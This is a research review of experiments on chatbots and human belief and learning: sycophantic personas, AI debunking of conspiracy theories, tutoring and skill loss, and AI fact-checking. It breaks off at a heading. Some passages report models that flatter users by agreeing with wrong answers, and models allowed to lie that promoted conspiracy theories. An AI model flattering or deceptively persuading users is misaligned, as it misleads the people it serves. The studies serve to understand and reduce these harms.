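Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people talked about gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one that affirmed their views or one that challenged them, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Affirming chatbots made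 people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the opposite.

The third experiment separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the question, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the rule-guessing result, where the agreeable chatbot's praise did no obvious harm. If the same holds elsewhere, developers who remove a chatbot's compliments without changing how it selects facts will make it less enjoyable but just as misleading.

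Rathje and colleagues also found that people considered agreeing chatbots unbiased and challenging ones highly biased. The Bayesian argument assumes that people make this mistake, since a one-sided sample misleads only people who think it is fair. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

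Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much weaker effects. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits and change its answer only if the user offered a good reason. The "soft" sycophant was told to criticise gently if at all, the "hard" one was told to agree even when this made it less accurate, and the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed each persona to accept a wrong answer, the objective persona ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the soft sycophant on 44.7% and the hard sycophant on 8.7%.

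Two hundred people then talked with one of these personas about three policies: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They rated their opinion and confidence before and after.

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft sycophant | Hard sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Opinion moved away from neutral | 19.0% | 28.3% | 28.0% | 26.4% |
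| Confidence fell | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |

Neither the average change in confidence nor the frequency of changed opinions differed significantly between the personas. Confidence fell more often with the objective persona and the hard sycophant than with the baseline, but the overall test for differences in how often it fell narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes. The hard sycophant result would be unexpected if agreement reliably made people more confident.

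This doesn't refute Rathje and colleagues. Each persona had only about 50 users, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The comparisons also differ. Rathje and colleagues' challenging chatbot questioned people's beliefs whatever they were, and Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, but the objective persona wasn't instructed to oppose anyone. A user with a sensible view of plastics might have heard much the same from it as from the baseline. The gap between agreement and opposition is probably wider than the gap between ordinary chatbots and ones that judge fairly, and a developer choosing how a chatbot should behave needs to know about the second gap.

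Users found the objective persona less respectful than the hard sycophant, rating it 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47. They were also less satisfied with it than with the baseline, giving it an average of 3.76 compared with 4.41. Naveed and Fain call this the "accuracy-approval gap". Approval may have depended on tone, though, because the instructions changed both how often the chatbot disagreed and how it expressed disagreement. Naveed and Fain suggest varying the two independently to test whether an assistant can stand by a correct answer without seeming disrespectful.

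In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. On this short task, people who got harsher feedback did not write significantly better or worse final emails. In the policy discussions, people did not rate the chatbot significantly higher for respect, satisfaction or trust when it was more sycophantic than the baseline. Developers who enforce rules against flattery may therefore lose some approval, but they would probably gain little by making chatbots flatter people more than current models do.

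### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can openly argue against the user. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model, instructed to persuade them "very effectively", then argued against the theory over three rounds, answering the evidence each person had given. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

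The idea was that earlier attempts had failed because they were too general. A person who believes that the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have a specific reason, such as the claim that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. A leaflet about trusting official sources doesn't address that claim, but a chatbot can reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point, so the beams could fail without melting.

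Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of about a fifth from where people started. In the first study, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people therefore still leaned towards believing their theory. The effect was about 6 points among those who called the theory extremely important to them.

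The first study followed up with participants after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound in belief. Belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered fell by about 3 points on average. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to new topics.

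The original data had errors. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal issued an expression of concern. In a notice for the journal's publisher, Phelan explains that the paper and the analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The corrected results still show a reduction of about 20% that lasts two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly.

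### Does a truer belief mean better reasoning?

A person who gives up a false belief is better off in one respect, but she might have done so because she weighed the evidence or because a fluent opponent wore her down. The two-month follow-up doesn't show which, because it measured what people believed and not why.

The accuracy of the AI's claims doesn't settle the question either. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker evaluated claims made by GPT-4 Turbo and rated 99.2% of them true and the rest misleading. But in the rule-guessing experiment, the confirming triples also fit the true rule, and they still misled people because the chatbot left out the others. Costello and colleagues' chatbot also selected evidence to support one side. That side was well chosen, so participants' beliefs became more accurate, but the participants didn't choose it and had no way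 to tell how fairly the chatbot had selected the evidence.

A better test is whether good arguments change people's beliefs more than bad ones do, just as reliance experiments compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. If belief in a false theory falls by 12 points when an AI argues against it and rises by 12 when the AI argues for it, people are following the AI. If belief falls by 12 but rises by only 3, something in the arguments must be making a difference.

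Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran this comparison with several models that were allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth was not consistently more effective. Compared with people who heard the case against a conspiracy, those who heard the case for one rated the AI as more informative and collaborative and said they trusted AI more.

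These people may not have reasoned badly. Someone who hears invented facts and can't check them may draw a sensible conclusion from them, like the Bayesian who trusted the chatbot's triples. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that people were responding to the claimed facts and not just to a confident voice. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model given that instruction may also argue a false case less forcefully or refuse to argue it at all, as GPT-5.2 nearly always did.

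People's sensitivity to facts can be exploited. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned different persuasion instructions to models and measured how many factual claims the models made, how accurate those claims were, and how far people's political attitudes moved. Instructions that led to more claims tended to persuade people more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Nobody can check dozens of claims during an eight- or nine-minute conversation, so people may judge a case by how much evidence it seems to contain. A developer who trained a chatbot to change minds, even for a good cause, could end up with one that makes more claims but is less accurate.

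The 2024 conspiracy dialogues are therefore good evidence that many believers respond to specific counterevidence, which some psychologists had doubted. They don't show that the conversations made anyone better at judging evidence. The small drop in belief in other conspiracy theories could reflect a more general skill, or it could reflect a vaguer sense that such theories are unreliable, which would lead people to doubt true accusations as well as false ones.

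One measure from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues does get closer to reasoning. They asked participants to compose mock social media posts. The posts improved greatly when the chatbot had argued against a conspiracy, but changed little when it had argued for one, even though participants' private ratings had changed. Perhaps people who had accepted a false theory didn't feel able to defend it to others, which is Elgin's standard for beliefs worth reasoning from. Or perhaps they were embarrassed to be seen promoting a conspiracy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking participants to defend their new belief in private, against an objection the chatbot had never raised.

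## Fractions and school mathematics: performance after the AI is removed

People can get every practice question right with a chatbot's help and still do worse on the next question without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, with 1,222 people, that tested for this effect. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked on the same problems without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

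Two of the experiments used fractions. The practice problems progressed from single-step problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, to multi-step ones, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so anyone could type "answer?" and copy the reply. People in both groups saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. The session took about 15 minutes.

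Participants could also press a button to skip a problem. Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence, the willingness to keep working at something difficult. A wrong answer isn't evidence of low persistence, because the participant may have tried hard without knowing how to divide fractions. There was no penalty for wrong answers in these experiments, so a person who was willing to try had no need to skip.

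Skipping is an imperfect measure of giving up. Everyone got the same pay however many problems they solved, so some people may have skipped problems because finishing sooner was a better use of their time. Others may have given up but typed a random fraction, which counted as an attempt. In the third experiment, which tested reading, Liu and colleagues partly corrected for random answers by counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

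| Three problems alone | Solved: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment. Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so skipping explains part of the gap in scores. But the AI group's extra skips make up only about half of the gap in each experiment. Even if the AI group had solved every extra problem it skipped, it would still have scored lower than the control group.

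### The first experiment's faulty exclusion rule

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying answers. These rules excluded 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 43 of the 163 in the control group (26%).

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that excluding some participants may have inflated the gap of 17 percentage points between the AI and control groups. The exclusions could account for most of the gap. If the excluded people would have solved one in five of the final problems, including them would give the AI group an average of 56% and the control group 60%. If they would have solved none, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

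The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them or failed the attention check, which removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap in scores shrank to 6 points, or about a fifth of a problem per person, but was still significant (*p* = 0.019). The gap was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems (78% against 85%). The difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.24), so the evidence that AI reduced persistence at fractions is weak.

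Other features of the second experiment may have helped the control group. The control group's instructions strongly encouraged people to use pen and paper and take their time, while the AI group's instructions invited people to ask for hints, answers or solutions. The control group also had three worked examples in a sidebar during practice, which Liu and colleagues added so that both groups would lose a sidebar before the test. Everyone had already seen the solutions once, but only the control group could keep consulting them.

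One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice set. People who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier had an advantage over those who had copied the answer, 11/20, from the chatbot. That advantage is a benefit of practice, but it may come more from remembering one problem than from skill with fractions.

The reading experiment gives better evidence about persistence. People read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the author of the second would respond to the first. One group did five of these with AI and the control group did five without it, then both groups did three alone. The AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group 1%. Each group had about 85 people, so the AI group skipped roughly 20 questions and the control group two or three. A few unmotivated people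 could have produced much of that difference, but the difference remained significant when the researchers removed the AI group's two lowest scorers.

### Answers, hints and no help

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant. Those who had mainly asked for answers did worst on the test. The pretest scores below are the test scores minus the changes Liu and colleagues report.

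| | Share of AI group | Pretest | Test alone | Skipped on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so comparing them may not show whether assistants that give hints and withhold answers would help. In the table, those who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%, even though both groups practised alone and had similar pretest scores. The AI can't have caused that difference, because neither group used it. People who turn down available answers are probably keener to learn, and three easy pretest problems wouldn't reveal that.

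The same could be true of people who asked for hints. Someone who asks how to find a common denominator when she could have had the answer probably cares about understanding the method. Giving hints to someone who only wants the answer may not have the same effect. He might ask for one hint after another until nothing is left to work out, or open a different chatbot.

It's also unclear whether the people who asked for answers lost any skill. Their scores fell by 11 points between the pretest and the test, but the test was harder than the pretest, which had only single-step problems. The control group's scores stayed level, perhaps because practice made up for the added difficulty. The people who asked for answers may have only missed that practice. A third group that spent the same time on something unrelated would show whether they lost skill or just missed practice. If that group also scored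 65%, asking for answers would have done no harm beyond the missed practice.

Skilled people might still lose an ability they stop using. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, in which experienced doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before. The doctors could have lost existing skill, but other things may also have changed at the clinics over the same period.

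### A plain chatbot and a tutor that withholds answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a Turkish high school that tested the design remedy by assigning students to different chatbots. Nearly a thousand students in about 50 classes took part in autumn 2023, and the main analysis covers 839 of them. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students did practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both sets of marks counted towards students' grades.

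Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and the rest had a tutor built on the same model. The two chatbots looked identical to students and differed only in their hidden instructions, which the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives in full.

The plain chatbot's instructions were to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's requests carefully. The tutor's much longer instructions required it to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck before it helped them. It then had to give as little information as possible, adding more only if they still struggled, and never reveal the full solution. It could confirm a correct answer, but if a student reached the correct answer without guidance, it had to ask for an explanation.

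Teachers also supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of likely mistakes. One problem asks for the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. If a student hasn't started, the tutor should ask what she knows about the slopes of parallel lines. If she says the slope is 2, it should point out that the equation isn't yet in the form that shows the slope. She would need to rearrange it to *y* = (2/3)*x* + 5/3, which has slope 2/3, and find the parallel line through the given point.

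| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by nearly half and lowered exam scores by 5.4 points, or 17% of the control group's score. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and barely changed exam scores. The standard error for the tutor's effect on the exam implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a large benefit is unlikely. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper about a campus tutoring system, warns against citing the trial as evidence that a guarded tutor improves learning. The tutor avoided the plain chatbot's harm to exam scores, but students who practised with it learned about as much as students who practised with their books.

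Students misjudged the effects of both chatbots. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. A school that relied on practice marks or student surveys would have judged both chatbots successful.

The tutor differed from the plain chatbot in accuracy as well as in withholding answers. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the plain chatbot, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. If the chatbot had harmed students by teaching them faulty methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems like the ones where its reasoning was wrong. The chatbot's reasoning errors clearly lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems.

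Bastani and colleagues think students were mostly copying. The chatbot's arithmetic errors hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students with the plain chatbot most often just asked for the answer. Those with the tutor sent more messages per problem, and over time they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. The fraction experiments support this explanation, because their assistant had the correct solutions and people who practised with it still did worse alone.

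The trial is much better evidence for a design remedy than the usage groups in the fraction experiment, because students didn't choose their chatbot. But the tutor changed several things at once. Perhaps most of the benefit came from asking for the student's work, or perhaps refusing to give the answer was enough. Separating the two would require another group whose tutor refused to give answers but didn't ask for the student's work.

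### Programmers learning a new library

Adults often learn while trying to finish a job, which gives them more reason to hand the work to AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half the participants had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a full solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

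The AI group scored about 50% and the control group about 65%, according to The Decoder's reading of the chart. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task within the 35-minute limit, while four of the 26 in the control group did not.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. If so, an assistant that prevents every error spares users frustration but also removes some of their practice.

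Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the AI. Three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. People in these groups had the AI write all the code, relied on it more and more, or repeatedly asked it to fix or check their work. The other three groups averaged between 65% and 86%. They asked only about concepts, requested explanations with the code, or had the AI write the code first and then asked questions about it.

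The seven programmers who asked only about concepts scored 65%, about the same as those without AI. The people who asked for hints about fractions also matched their control group. The groups of programmers had only two to seven people each, and they too had chosen how to work. All the participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, which may have encouraged some to delegate work they would have done themselves in a new job.

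The pilot studies also show that it is hard to keep a control group from using AI. On the first recruitment platform, 35% of people in the no-AI condition used it, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform and checked screen recordings, while Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking people not to use AI. Secret AI use during the final problems could have widened or narrowed the gap Liu and colleagues found between groups, depending on which group used it more.

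### Designs that improved unassisted performance

Some AI help improves what people can do alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. The same campus tutoring paper cites a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues, in which undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of just listening.

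Human teaching is a harder standard for an AI tutor to match than pupils working alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools. Some got help from a human tutor and others from LearnLM, an AI tutor that mostly asked questions. The LearnLM pupils did at least as well on every measure of learning. But a human tutor reviewed each of LearnLM's messages before the pupil saw it, so the result may not apply to an unsupervised chatbot.

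Longer trials followed in 2026. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. On that scale, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the effects in Turkey at −0.19 for the plain chatbot and −0.01 for the tutor. An effect of −0.19 would move a student from the middle of the control group down to about the 42nd percentile.

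*One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, an online learning site, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, had instructions to coach them without giving answers. Mathematics achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or up to 0.14 for students who took part actively all year. The gain is small but lasted well beyond a single lesson. Students also had the site's other materials, so Khanmigo may account for only part of the gain.

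In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let teachers build their own AI tools. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much each class's exam scores changed from previous terms. If scores rose by five points in classes with the tools and by two points in the others, the estimated effect would be three points.

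Scores on AI-free exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, but the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. This was sometimes hard to enforce. One instructor rewrote the chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

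The trial can't show that making students try first caused the improvement. Instructors also built practice exams, business simulations and tools for finding course material, and the average class combined three teaching functions. The instructors knew which term had the new tools, and designing them may have led them to teach the whole course better. Li and colleagues excluded classes whose curriculum or exams had changed meaningfully, but changes in a teacher's enthusiasm are harder to detect. As in Turkey, students' opinions didn't reliably reflect their learning, since exam scores improved but course evaluations didn't.

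A study of a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei tested a different design choice, how to select practice problems. All 770 students had the same AI tutor. Some got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while others got problems whose difficulty was chosen by a program using signals such as their conversations with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unassisted final exam. According to The Hechinger Report, beginners gained most, and students who already knew some Python did just as well with the fixed order. All the students had volunteered for the course, so they were probably keener than most. The result suggests that a designer could improve learning by changing what students practise, without changing how the chatbot answers.

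### How much the harm matters

One objection to the negative findings is that the sessions were short. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about 15 minutes of practice, and they say they can't tell whether the effect fades by the next day or builds up with daily use. Bastani and colleagues gave their exams at the end of the same lesson. However, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

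The longer trials from 2026 don't answer the objection, because none compared a coaching chatbot with a plain one. The clearest harm comes from brief use of chatbots that give answers and the clearest benefits from months of use of tools designed for teaching, so the difference could be due to the design, the length of use or the teachers' involvement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Trials can measure learning but cover relatively few people, while companies' usage records cover far more but don't measure what people learn.

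Calculators are another reason for doubt, since people worried about them too. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. Bastani and colleagues argue that chatbots differ from calculators because they can do a much wider range of intellectual work and often make mistakes. The second difference matters less now that models have improved, and the fraction experiments found harm even though the assistant had the right answers. Neither Liu's team nor Bastani's included a group with a calculator or an answer key, so the harm may come from having answers available in any form.

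Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few adults need to divide fractions by hand, and a programmer who forgets how Trio starts a task can look it up. Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a tool could do the calculations. That is a good reason to protect practice in schools, but it doesn't apply to the adults in their experiments.

Other skills remain useful even when AI is always available. In its account of the Trio study, Anthropic notes that programmers still need to catch errors in AI-written code. The quiz is only indirect evidence of this skill, because people took it without an assistant, which most programmers would have at work. Researchers could test the skill more directly by giving both groups AI-written Trio code with a planted fault and letting everyone use the assistant to look for it. If the people who had learned with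 AI missed the fault more often, their weaker understanding would be hurting their work even with the assistant.

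## News checking: giving a verdict or guiding the user's own check

A reader who wants to know whether a rumour is true may need only the answer, whereas a pupil who copies an answer misses the point of the exercise. A fact-checking tool can give the reader a verdict, guide her through a check or leave her to do it alone. Churina and colleagues compared these three formats in a study of Althea, their AI fact-checking system.

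One test claim was that Duolingo, a language-learning app, had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. The claim was true, but only 38% of participants judged it correctly before they had any help.

The automated format, "Summary", began with the verdict "Supported". A short paragraph explained that Duolingo had removed the sentence and apologised publicly, and that the fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim true. People could explore further evidence but didn't have to. One participant asked for the fact-check and agreed with the verdict, explaining that Snopes, "although not always correct, often is".

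The hybrid format, "Exploratory", started without a verdict. Users chose whether to check the source, existing fact-checks, other evidence or opposing views, and gave an opinion after each step. One participant asked where the claim came from. Althea identified the source as a post on X and prompted the participant to say whether this made them more or less confident. The participant thought social media wasn't very credible, and Althea's interim verdict was "Not Enough Evidence". The participant then asked for fact-checks and got the same Snopes rating as in the Summary format.

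This exchange left out a useful lesson. Althea had listed Duolingo as the speaker. If the post came from Duolingo's own account, it was excellent evidence of an apology, even if social media is generally unreliable.

In the human-centred format, "Self-search", people saw only a claim and its source, and were invited to use any websites or tools they normally would. A fourth group read other news stories and did no checking.

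### Accuracy now and ten days later

Churina and colleagues randomly assigned 640 people to the Summary, Exploratory and other-news groups, and later recruited another 321 for the Self-search group. Everyone judged five claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. About 600 people returned roughly ten days later. Without Althea, they all judged five new claims, and everyone outside the Self-search group also judged the five they had seen before.

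| | Other news | Summary | Exploratory | Self-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first session | 59.1% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 73.2% |
| Right later, same claims | 49.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% | not tested |
| Right later, new claims | 61.4% | 60.8% | 58.7% | 77.1% |
| Confidence, first session (1–5) | 3.80 | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Confidence later (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 4.30 |

Both AI formats helped a lot at first. On the Duolingo claim, 93% of people who used Summary and 90% of those who used Exploratory were right, compared with 50% of those who read other news. But ten days later, most of the benefit was gone, even on the same claims. The AI groups' lead over the other-news group had shrunk from about 25 points to 8 or 9. The benefit faded much faster than in the conspiracy dialogues, where the change in belief lasted two months.

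On new claims, the AI groups had no lead. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the study could have missed a small amount of learning, but a gain near the original 25 points is very unlikely.

Churina and colleagues say that confidence tracked accuracy. Confidence did rise and fall with accuracy in the AI groups, but a five-point scale can't show whether people were overconfident. The later ratings are also hard to compare across groups, because the Self-search group rated new claims and the other groups rated old ones.

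### Do the data establish a trade-off?

Churina and colleagues describe a trade-off between immediate accuracy and "metalearning", a skill at checking claims that lasts after the system is gone. At face value the trade-off is large, since Summary beat Self-search by 11 points in the first session but trailed it by 16 points on new claims later.

The randomised groups don't show this trade-off, though. Summary and Exploratory users were nearly equally accurate at both sessions, so guiding people didn't lower their accuracy or teach them anything measurable. Perhaps the guided format still left users too little to do, since Althea found the sources, described their reliability and fetched the Snopes verdict. Churina and colleagues report that Exploratory users kept better checking habits. But their follow-up score reflects only the size of the change since the first session, not its direction,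 so people who dropped a habit could score as highly as people who strengthened it.

The case for a trade-off therefore rests on Self-search, which wasn't part of the random assignment. Only 46% of that group returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the others, and those who did may have been more motivated. When Churina and colleagues tested this by removing roughly the top third of the returning Self-search scores, the group's lead fell to 4 or 5 points and was no longer significant. The test is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the group's lead depends on who returned.

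Self-search is also unlikely to have taught people so much. The instructions described no method, and Churina and colleagues never told participants which claims were true, so someone who trusted a bad website in the first session had no way to find out.

The Self-search group seems to have started ahead and stayed ahead. Among people who returned, its accuracy rose from 75.8% on the first claims to 77.1% on the new ones, while the other-news group's rose slightly more, from 58.2% to 61.4%. Churina and colleagues compare Self-search's rise with the other-news group's fall on repeated claims, which makes Self-search appear to gain 10 points. But the two sets of claims were not equally hard, since the other-news group got 61% of the new claims right in the follow-up session and only 49% of the repeated ones.

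Self-search participants could look things up in the first session. Keeping their lead at the follow-up without searching would suggest a lasting skill, and the paper says they had no tools then. However, the paper reproduces a Self-search page that invites participants to search the web, and the claim on that page isn't among the ten listed for the first session. If the researchers used the page again at the follow-up, the Self-search group may still have been searching while the others answered from memory.

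The data therefore show that Althea's help didn't carry over to new claims, but they don't show that searching alone taught people to verify such claims. To test whether it did, researchers would have to assign people to Self-search at random and give every group the same follow-up with web searches blocked.

### Four weeks with a persuasive chatbot

One session may be too short to teach people much. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. Of the 105 people they recruited, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

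In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants worked alone to judge four headline-image pairs, two real and two fake. They then discussed each pair with a GPT-4o chatbot that could search Google and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. Straight afterwards, they judged the same pairs again, then judged four new ones alone.

The press figures need some correction:

| Press account | What the paper reports |
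|---|---|
| 21% more accurate with AI | A rise of 21.3 percentage points, averaged over three sessions, on the items people had just discussed |
| 15.3% worse without AI by week four | A fall of 15.3 points on the test straight after AI use, compared with the same test at week 0 |
| A quarter thought they were improving | Coders put 18 of 67 people (27%) in a group whose written answers showed growing trust in the AI |

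MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* says that performance fell "compared to before the study started", but people took the week 0 test behind that figure after using the chatbot. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* correctly places the decline "immediately after using AI". On the test taken before AI use, accuracy fell by 6.8 points between weeks 0 and 4, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

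Even that distinction is uncertain. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and if the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6. People may have done worse mainly because they had just used the chatbot, or their unassisted accuracy may have gradually declined on both tests.

### What could explain the fall

The study had no group without AI, so people could have done worse because they were bored by the third session or tired after four conversations. The items at week 4 could also have been harder. Rani and colleagues chose items at random, but their analysis adjusted for differences between people and not between items. Each test had four new items, so a fall of 15.3 points means about 0.6 fewer right answers per person. A few unusually convincing fakes could account for much of that.

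The decline was almost entirely on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed stable. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became less vigilant once they trusted the AI to verify things for them. That would fit the pattern, but so would fake items that were harder to spot. In Althea's randomised groups, people who had used the AI did about as well on new claims as people who had read other news, but they had used it only once, so repeated use might still do harm.

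The study also provides little evidence about overreliance, because Rani and colleagues removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot had judged wrongly. Accepting the chatbot's answer was therefore a good policy in the experiment. In 81% of the conversations that began with the person giving a wrong answer, the person changed it. If the six items had been kept, the chatbot would have been wrong on 11% of items, and accepting its answer would sometimes have led people to give up a right one.

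### Feeling taught

The claim that a quarter of participants felt they were improving while getting worse is stronger than the evidence. That quarter is the 18 people who doubted the chatbot at first and later said it had taught them something. Rani and colleagues don't report this group's accuracy separately, so the paper doesn't show whether their accuracy fell. Another 12 people were positive about the chatbot throughout, so more than a quarter may have felt they were learning.

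The categories also overlap. Rani and colleagues quote the same participant, who reported being "fairly passive", both as a growing sceptic and as someone developing dependence. A better test would be to ask people after each unassisted round how many items they thought they had got right. The researchers collected confidence ratings for each item, but their analysis of the unassisted tests covers only accuracy.

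People can easily mistake hearing an explanation for learning to detect fakes. In one conversation, a participant saw a fake news item about the World Economic Forum in Davos and was 60% sure it was fake. The chatbot described the Forum's purpose, its founder and some of its projects, but never pointed out anything suspicious in the picture or headline. The participant's confidence that the item was fake rose to 75%, which was closer to the truth, but the chatbot hadn't shown them what to look for in other fakes.

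### Do visual tips transfer?

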